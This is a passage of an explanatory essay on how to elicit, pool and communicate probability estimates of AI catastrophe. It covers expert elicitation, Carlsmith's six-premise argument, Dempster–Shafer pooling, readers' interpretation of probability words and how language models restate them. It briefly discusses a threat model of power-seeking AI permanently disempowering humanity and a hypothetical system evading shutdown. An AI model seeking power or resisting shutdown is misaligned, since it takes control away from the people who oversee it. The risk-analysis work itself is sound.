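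Those enormous numbers depend on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference between them. The test becomes far easier if both forecasters get the same rare events. If the events are independent, each has a true probability of 0.1%, and the cautious forecaster always says 1%, the better forecaster has about a 96% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score after 300 questions. A tournament could therefore identify people who generally exaggerate small risks. It would still need hundreds of questions about unlikely events, and doing well on rare storms or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

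Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, so scoring doesn't have to wait for outcomes. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring, and the 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction. There is little decisive evidence to find, and anyone entering a new tournament can look up the old medians and stay close to them. If these forecasters agreed, it could be because they had found the same evidence or only because they had read the same report.

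## How to build an interval from arguments and from several experts

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so readers have to judge an interval by how someone arrived at it. An expert can state an interval directly, or build one by splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating each step. An analyst can also combine the answers of several experts, though different methods give very different results.

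### Questions for one expert

The IDEA protocol ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate", "aggregate") is a procedure for collecting judgements from a group of experts. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to ask each expert for the probability of a single event. They ask for the lowest plausible probability first, then the highest, then a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Asking for the bounds first makes experts think about the evidence for extreme values, and the word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as 0 to 100%.

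For AI catastrophe, an analyst could proceed like this:

1. Write down the event, the date and any conditions, for example "by the end of 2070, AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity".
2. Ask for the lowest probability the expert can defend, and why it could not be lower.
3. Ask for the highest probability in the same way.
4. Ask for a best guess. Someone with an imprecise credence may not have one and should not have to invent it.
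5. Test both ends as betting prices.
6. Write down what evidence would move each end.

Suppose the expert answers 1 to 20%, and a ticket pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. The expert should refuse to buy or sell the ticket at any price between 1 and 20 cents. If they would pay 3 cents for it, the bottom of their range is too low. If they would not sell it for 25 cents, the top is too low.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price an expert would pay for one is a poor guide to their credence. The analyst can instead ask whether the catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If one ball is red, an expert whose range is 1 to 20% should not answer "less likely". If 10 are red, "I can't say" is a good answer, and if 30 are red, the expert should answer "less likely".

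Notes on what evidence would move each end of the range let other people check whether an expert revises it in response to events. IDEA facilitators ask what could happen to make an estimate high or low. An expert might write that the top of the range would fall from 20% to 10% if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals reliably, and that the bottom would rise from 1% to 5% if a system evaded shutdown for a month.

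A range from these questions is closer to a credal interval than to a second-order distribution. Hemming and colleagues deliberately do not ask experts how sure they are of their own probabilities, because people find that hard to answer. The ends of the range therefore do not correspond to any percentile, as *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* points out. The protocol also does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, so an analyst who needs a mean for a calculation has to ask for one.

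The ends of the interval need not be exact. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for risks with little or no history. An expert who cannot justify choosing 1% over 2% can place the lower end between 1% and 10%.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it only 30 to 35% of the time, and the estimation method participants used made almost no difference. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked its experts for 80% ranges because people tend to be less overconfident with those.

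For measurable quantities, the IDEA protocol adds a fourth question, which is how sure the expert is that the range contains the true value. The analyst then rescales everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert predicts 10 to 40 serious AI incidents next year, with a best guess of 20, and is 60% sure of the range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 47. Experts sometimes ask why they should state their confidence if the analyst will change the range anyway. Hemming and colleagues answer that stating it makes experts less overconfident.

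Talking to other experts also helps. Researchers studying threats to New Zealand bays collected estimates before and after a workshop. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports evidence that the workshop reduced overconfidence. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and a second round of estimates after discussion improved on the first.

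All these studies used quantities that someone could eventually look up. The probability of AI catastrophe has no true value to check a range against, so nobody can show that experts' ranges for it are too narrow. Still, it would be surprising if people who are overconfident about these quantities were not also overconfident about a much harder question. An analyst can test for overconfidence by asking each expert for 80% ranges on, say, 20 AI measurements due within a few months. If only eight of the 20 ranges contain the result, the expert should probably widen their range for catastrophe too. Wider ranges are less useful to a decision maker, though, and a range of 0 to 100% is no help even though it is never wrong.

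### Carlsmith's six premises

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear meltdown by working out which sequences of failures could cause one and how likely each failure is. Wisakanto and colleagues want to adapt this approach to AI, but they warn that an AI system doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. A forecaster therefore has to use judgement to estimate how likely each step is.

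The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. It divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. In 2023, superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment estimated probabilities for the same premises, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Every probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

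| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 10 points lower | 10 points higher | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
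| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** | **0.2%** |

Lowering or raising every input by ten points gives a range of 1.6 to 12.7%, so forecasters who disagree only slightly about each step can disagree eightfold about the conclusion. The ten points are arbitrary, so to get a credal interval, Carlsmith would have to give the lowest and highest defensible value for each premise, with reasons. He would also have to think that all six could be at their lowest together, or all at their highest. If each input were equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low, independently of the others, all six would be too high only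 1 time in 64. But the errors may well be linked, since someone who overestimates how carefully people will handle AI will probably do so at several steps.

Using his own low and high inputs, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. A 40% result requires the six inputs to average about 86%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He advised readers not to put much weight on the numbers.

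Changing the probability of a 40% premise by ten points changes the result by a quarter, while cutting that of the 95% premise by ten points lowers the result by only about a tenth. The fifth premise accounts for the largest share of the difference between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Replacing only his 40% with their 5% reduces his result from 5.1% to 0.6%. Anyone trying to narrow the range should therefore look first for evidence about whether people could contain a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

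Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, because it concerns how bad the future would be if AI systems held power. Two forecasters who agree completely about what will happen could still give overall estimates that differ by a factor of 2.4, if one assigns this premise 95% and the other 40%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to above 10%. Setting the first premise to 100% would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he must also have raised other inputs or given more weight to routes to catastrophe outside the argument. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He gave no date for this figure and no breakdown by premise, so it cannot replace the 5% in the table.

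### Linked premises and missing routes

Multiplying the six numbers is correct only if the forecaster estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to do this, which makes the result too low. Suppose you think people are equally likely to handle AI carelessly or competently. If they are careless, each of three premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, and if they are competent, each has a 20% chance. Each premise is 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is ½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 26%. Assuming the first premise is true should raise your estimate for the second from 50% to 68%, because the first would be a sign of carelessness.

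Long arguments may also produce low results because people hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so every extra premise pulls the product down. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20%, and again got about 5%. Moving all three inputs up or down by ten percentage points gives a range of 1.4 to 10.1%, which is close to the range from six premises. He doubts this check is worth much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. A short argument can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

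The superforecasters' answers may not show the same bias. Their median was 1% when they estimated the whole argument directly, five times the 0.2% from multiplying their medians for each premise, but multiplying medians can produce a gap even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two premises. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median is 9%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. An analyst should therefore multiply each expert's numbers before pooling the results.

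Even a perfect calculation covers only one route to catastrophe. Power-seeking AI could cause a disaster even if some of the six premises are false, for example if researchers built it out of curiosity despite weak incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters that do not involve power-seeking AI, such as people using AI to seize power. These could add just as much risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 12%, half from loss of control and half from other routes, assuming that by 2070 people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities.

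If other routes also doubled the risk in Carlsmith's case, a range of 1.6 to 12.7% for power-seeking AI would become 3.2 to 25% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. An analyst who publishes the first range should say that it covers only one route.

### Pooling experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, like the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. An analyst can report the full range, 0.1% to 25%, or average the two estimates. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%, about seven times the 1.8% given by the geometric mean of the odds.

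Reporting the full range requires no judgement about which expert is better, but it assumes that both should be included and that the evidence rules out values outside the range. One expert with an extreme estimate can widen the range, and adding more experts can never narrow it. An analyst who later describes values near 2% as more likely than those near 20% is relying on weights that the range does not include.

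The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the two experts has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be right. The overall probability is then ½ × 0.1% + ½ × 25% = 12.55%. This assumption fits quite well when the experts have fundamentally different pictures of the world, as the sceptics and the concerned group did. The higher number dominates the result. If the sceptic's probability fell a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean would fall only to 12.50%.

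For the geometric mean, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

√(0.001/0.999 × 0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.0183

These odds correspond to a probability of 1.8%. The calculation treats the two opinions as different readings of the same evidence and gives a compromise whose odds differ from each expert's by the same factor. The low number matters far more here. If the sceptic changed their answer to 0.001%, the pooled figure would fall to 0.2%, and if any expert answered exactly zero, it would fall to zero whatever the others thought.

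An advantage of the geometric mean is that updating on new evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which doubles each expert's odds. The geometric mean then rises to 3.5%, whether the analyst updates the experts separately or updates the pooled figure. With the arithmetic mean, updating the experts first gives 20.1%, while updating the pooled figure gives 22.3%. The 22.3% figure is right for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct, because the test result also makes the concerned expert more likely to be the correct one.

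Statisticians call this advantage external Bayesianity. Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling for experts who have read the same evidence, but says the term means that the order of combining experts does not matter. That is a different property, and repeated equal-weight pooling lacks it. If you pool two experts' estimates and then pool the result with a third expert's, the third expert gets as much weight as the first two together.

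Experts may also give ranges. The usual IDEA method averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately. If one expert says 0.01% to 1% and another says 5% to 40%, the result is about 2.5% to 20.5%, which excludes everything the first expert considers plausible. The full range, 0.01% to 40%, covers both experts' ranges. Hemming and colleagues defend averaging because it is simple, but they report that it performed poorly against another method in a large comparison covering 73 studies. The other method fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combines the distributions. This requires weights on the values within each expert's range, which an expert with an imprecise credence does not have.

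Discussing estimates before pooling them can matter more than the formula used to pool them. In one exercise in the practical guide, experts estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish on a reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the group's mean to 10.16. After the group talked, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues recommend discussing an outlier instead of deleting it, and they don't require experts to reach a consensus.

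Discussion does not always bring people's estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, sceptics and concerned experts discussed AI for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates. Groups that are meant to discuss a question may also do little of it. A participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, commenting on Carlsmith's superforecasting post, wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup.

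An analyst combining several experts' estimates cannot easily give more weight to the better experts, because they are hard to identify. Hemming and colleagues found that years of experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but no expert has a track record of forecasting extinction from AI. Confidence is also a poor guide, since more confident people are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. Without a good reason for unequal weights, the analyst should publish the individual estimates and the full range, and name the method used for any average.

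### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, writing in May 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests collecting different numbers. He uses Dempster–Shafer theory, in which Belief measures the evidence for a claim and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. In his example of a die with three unseen faces, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one visible face has a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because two visible faces are blank.

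Lohn writes the three parts of an opinion (certainty for, certainty against and ignorance) as a triplet, [C, N, I], which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In general:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

For the die, Belief and Plausibility are the two ends of the credal interval. Lohn cautions that they do not always bound a probability once someone has combined conflicting sources.

The theory suits evidence that may be worthless. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, you have 80% Belief in his guilt. You have no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness tells you nothing either way, so the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%. Similarly, a policymaker might think an AI expert is 30% reliable. If the expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0], the policymaker multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06,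 0.24, 0.7].

Lohn then combines the judgments of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The analyst multiplies each part of one expert's triplet by each part of the other's. A product counts towards catastrophe if both parts are for catastrophe, or if one is for catastrophe and the other is for ignorance. It counts as conflict if one part is for catastrophe and the other is for safety. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other products so that they sum to one.

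If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The weight on which both experts agree is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 and 0.68 by their sum, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

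| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
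| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Geometric pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two opinions can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Much of the difference comes from the first column, so an analyst should ask the experts what they mean by the remainder rather than guess.

Dempster's rule can give a result below both experts' estimates, as when it combines 15% and 20% into 4.2%. The rule assumes that the experts are independent, which AI experts rarely are, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. It also counts any probability below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. If the analyst's starting point were 10%, estimates of 15% and 20% would both be evidence for catastrophe, and combining them by Bayes' theorem would give 28%. For the experts at 0.1% and 25%, if neither assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives 0.03%, which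 is lower than the sceptic's figure. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.03% and a Plausibility of 25%, which is close to the full range of the two estimates.

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will change little and 1% certain that it will cause a catastrophe, while another is 99% certain that it will make everyone rich and 1% certain of catastrophe. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance.

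### From a triplet to a probability

For an expert who assigns 0.001 to catastrophe (C), 0.003 to safety (N) and 0.996 to ignorance, Lohn's implied probability, C / (C + N), is 25%, although the expert has almost no evidence either way. In the footnote that gives this formula, he also says that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would give 0.001 + 0.498 = 49.9%, about twice what the formula gives, so his two descriptions are inconsistent.

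When you divide C by C + N, you assume that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence you already have. For the die, you assume that a third of the hidden faces have stars, as a third of the visible ones do. That may be reasonable when you have seen half the faces. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], you apply a ratio from 0.4% of the evidence to the other 99.6%. Moving just 0.001 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe then raises the result from 25% to 40%. With complete ignorance, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

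An equal split is more stable, but it turns ignorance into a high probability of catastrophe. That probability rises from 0.1% to 25% for Lohn's possible sceptic triplet, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and from 25% to almost 50% for his possible triplet for the concerned group, [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups' 250-fold disagreement shrinks to a factor of two solely because of how the ignorance is divided. Keeping Belief and Plausibility separate is safer, and for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it gives a range of 0.1% to 99.7%.

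Lohn acknowledges that the different combination rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes", which he calls an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts may estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. But it may be easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether the expert's claim is true. He mainly wants to communicate risk better, and he allows that ordinary probability may be the best tool.

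## How readers understand probability words

People often describe the risk of AI catastrophe with verbal probability terms, which are words or phrases for a probability, such as "unlikely" or "a small chance". When Christiano writes "meaningful risk", for example, readers have to guess whether he means 2% or 40%. Intelligence officials noticed in the 1950s how badly these terms can fail to convey a probability, and psychologists have since measured how readers interpret them.

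### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65%, but the official and his staff had assumed something much lower. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Experts who sign a joint statement about a "serious risk" from AI could easily have similarly different probabilities in mind.

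Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give probability words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to 11 terms, but decided that intelligence was never exact enough to support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and defined five grades.

| Term | Central chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
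| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

On this table, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe would be "almost certainly not", and a 15% chance would have no term at all. Later official scales differ from Kent's and from one another. Under the current American intelligence standard, a 10% chance is "very unlikely", defined as 5 to 20%. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, it is "unlikely", which covers everything below 33%.

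Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted to ban phrases such as "distinctly possible". An analyst who cannot defend any probability range for AI catastrophe might want such a word, but readers do not understand "possible" as "odds unknown". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses 20 older studies as its human benchmark. In those studies, people put "possible" at 37% on average, with some answers close to zero and others close to 50%.

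Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the project gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the term. Kent admitted this and gave up on printing the table at the back of every estimate. The editors who later reissued his essay wrote that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". A survey by Wark, another CIA author, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms (*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*).

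### Readers drift towards 50 percent

The IPCC published a numerical definition for each of its probability terms, as Kent had wanted to do. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and give a number for each probability term. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when people had the definitions available.

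In 2012, Budescu's team published a larger experiment with a nationally representative American sample. One group saw only the words, another could also consult the table of definitions, and a third saw a numerical range beside each word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time in the first group, 19% in the second and 30% in the third. The table therefore did not help. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%, a difference of only 10 points. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as below 33% and "likely" as above 66%, so the two should be at least 33 points apart.

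A 2014 study by the same team covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them, with very similar results across the samples. Their answers agreed with the definitions 27% of the time when they had a link to the table, and 40% of the time when the range was printed in the sentence.

The average interpretation of a probability word can be closer to 50% than the typical reader's interpretation. If a term means 5%, a reader can answer at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so careless answers pull the average towards the middle. For example, if four readers in five take "unlikely" to mean 20% and the fifth misreads the question and answers 80%, the average is 32%. The size of this shift also varies between experiments. Wintle and colleagues' participants took "unlikely" to mean 29% when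 it appeared in a sentence and 22% when it stood alone.

In the 2012 experiment, people's interpretations of the same sentence also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Putting the range beside the word helped regardless of those views. This matters for AI risk because a report's readers may include both people who think catastrophe is nearly certain and people who think it is science fiction.

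### A number beside each word

Wintle and colleagues compared ways of showing readers the definitions of probability words. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and gave each person eight sentences from American intelligence reports. The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" twice each. For each sentence, people gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors meant.

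One group saw no definitions. Another could click a link to a table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 65% |
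| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the width shared by the reader's range and the official range, divided by the total width the two cover. If a reader answers 1 to 15% for "very unlikely", which is officially 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points and cover 19, so the overlap is 53%. This measure is harsh on narrow answers. A reader who answers 8 to 12% gets only 27%, although that answer falls entirely inside the official range. The share of best estimates inside the official range is easier to interpret, and it shows the same advantage for brackets.

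The main problem with a table is that people often don't look at it. Only 47% of the group with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. In Budescu's 2014 study, people followed the link about one time in eight. This is unsurprising, since most readers assume they know what an ordinary word like "unlikely" means.

Even people who opened the table at least once averaged only 44% overlap. They may also have been more careful readers to begin with, so the table may have helped less than that figure suggests. If the range is in the sentence, readers of a long report don't have to remember a definition from a table at the front or go back to look it up. Writing out both ends of the range also helps. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers drifted less towards 50% when "unlikely" came with "0–33%" than when it came with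 "<33%".

The experimenters asked people what the authors meant and, in the best format, printed the numerical range in brackets beside the probability word. The results therefore show that readers notice a number beside a word, but not that they remember it the next day or use it in a decision. Even in that format, 18% of best estimates fell outside the range the reader had just seen.

Analysts may also resist printing numbers. Between 2004 and 2011, the head of a Canadian intelligence unit introduced them alongside probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff worried that readers would think someone had calculated the numbers, but he reported that people got used to them and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

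In a report on AI, a range in brackets after a probability word could be either the word's definition or the analyst's own estimate. If an analyst with a credal interval of 1 to 20% writes "unlikely (1–20%)", readers could mistake the range for a definition of "unlikely". Writing "unlikely (0–33%)" correctly gives the IPCC's definition but omits the analyst's interval. The analyst can avoid the confusion by writing "unlikely: we estimate 1 to 20%".

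### Severity and base rates

Readers can take the same word to mean different probabilities when it describes different events, partly because of the base rate, which is how often such events normally happen. They will probably think of a higher number for "a slight chance" of a headache after taking a drug than for "a slight chance" of blindness, because they know that headaches are common. Wintle and colleagues report that even weather forecasters, who are trained to use fixed numbers for their terms, vary as much as other people in how they interpret them when the context changes.

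The meaning of a probability word also depends on the severity of the outcome, so the same word may imply different probabilities for an infection and a death. Doctors sometimes soften bad news by telling a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often notice this and assume a higher probability than the word suggests. But a reader who expects campaigners to exaggerate disasters may assume a lower one. Severe events are usually rare, so in everyday cases it is hard to separate the effect of severity from that of the base rate.

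An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe and has no agreed base rate. A reader may take "unlikely" to mean almost zero because it has never happened, or 25% because humans have driven other species extinct. If a report says only "unlikely", readers may therefore assume it means the probability they already believed. The sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment could both use the word correctly without revealing their disagreement, since 0.1% and 25% are both "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

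"High risk" and "low risk" are also ambiguous. Students and doctors have taken "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50% and "low risk" to mean about 5 to 10%, but on a scale proposed for British medicine in 1996, any risk above 1% is high. A 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore low by the first standard and high by the second. "High risk" also does not separate the probability of an outcome from its stakes. Most people would consider a 10% chance of losing civilisation enormous, partly because of how much would be lost.

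### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two terms can convey nearly the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. The experiments compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small possibility". A negative term draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen, and a positive one to the chance that it will.

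In the first experiment, 301 British residents gave a percentage for one of four terms. The averages were similar, at 19% for "unlikely", 18% for "the likelihood is low", and 15% for both "a small probability" and "a small possibility". Participants then completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" with either a reason to expect a flood ("it is close to the river") or a reason not to expect one ("it is far from the river"). When the term was "unlikely", 91% chose the reason against a flood, compared with 21% when it was "a small possibility".

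Participants also imagined a climate scientist in a televised discussion who said that a temperature rise of 3°C was "unlikely". Of those who read this wording, 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the other speakers and 15% thought the scientist agreed. Of those who read "a small possibility" instead, 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 34% thought the scientist agreed. A second experiment, with 481 people, found a similar pattern. These responses may reflect how people normally use the words. In earlier research, people were more likely to call a 30% probability "unlikely" if someone else had just said 50%, and "a chance" if someone had just said 10%. An AI researcher who says that catastrophe is "unlikely" may likewise seem to be contradicting someone who is more worried.

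"Unlikely" also made people think of more extreme outcomes. In the second experiment, participants saw a chart of 200 climate model results, with sea-level rises between 50 and 90 centimetres. When asked to complete "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise…" with an amount, 60% chose one that no model had produced. Only 11% did so when the sentence used "a small possibility" instead. Most of them could read the chart correctly. If the same happens with AI, a reader who learns that a "catastrophe" is unlikely may imagine human extinction when the word referred to a million deaths.

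The fifth experiment is the most useful for choosing between words and numbers. Each of its 802 participants received one of four statements about global warming reaching 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Average concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
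| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range, much like "a small probability", drew attention to the event and suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did. Rewording the sentence to say what was likely not to happen had no such benefit.

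Juanchich and colleagues expected the wording to change how worried people felt about climate change, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. One participant said the negative wording was alarming because it seemed to deny a serious problem. In the sixth experiment, the team therefore asked how much concern and action the statement was meant to provoke, and "a small probability" scored higher than "unlikely". Because this question was about the writer's intent rather than the readers' own worry, the result doesn't overturn the earlier null result.

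Some evidence suggests that wording affects what people do. In a computer game, players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". Deciding whether to support a restriction on AI development takes much more thought than evacuating in a game, which a player can do in one move, and nobody knows whether one word would affect that decision.

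The results on scientific agreement are the hardest to apply to AI. Most climate scientists agree on the basics, so wording that makes them look divided misleads the public. But AI experts are divided about catastrophe, so a writer who chose "a small probability" to make them seem united would also mislead people. It would be more honest to publish the spread of their estimates and use whichever wording draws attention to the right event.

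The effect also depends on what readers already believe. In the sixth experiment, "unlikely" reduced perceived agreement mainly when the forecast described less warming than people expected. The difference was not significant for a larger temperature rise that exceeded many people's expectations. Readers who expected a lot of warming may have reasonably assumed that most scientists would not call the smaller rise unlikely. An audience that finds AI catastrophe far-fetched might find "unlikely" unsurprising and infer no disagreement from it.

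All the participants were from the UK, and the team says researchers still need to test policymakers and climate scientists. The terms stood for probabilities of roughly 15 to 25%, so the results may not hold for a 0.1% chance of extinction, which many readers might round to zero under either wording.

### When a language model retells the estimate

People increasingly use language models to summarise and rewrite long documents, so readers may not see the words the analyst chose. To keep the meaning, a model has to interpret the original term correctly, choose an equivalent one, and express the same degree of certainty. Researchers tested each of these abilities in 2026, though AI companies have since released stronger models.

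Models rank probability words in the same order as people do. Petridis and colleagues prompted 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 terms, ten times per term. The models' numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher for most other terms, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. If a model uses the same scale when it writes, its "unlikely" will mean a higher probability than the reader assumes, and the reader will underestimate the risk.

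The team also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. On average, the second number differed from the original by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of that size is small for a probability near 50%, but it could triple a stated 2% chance of catastrophe. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time.

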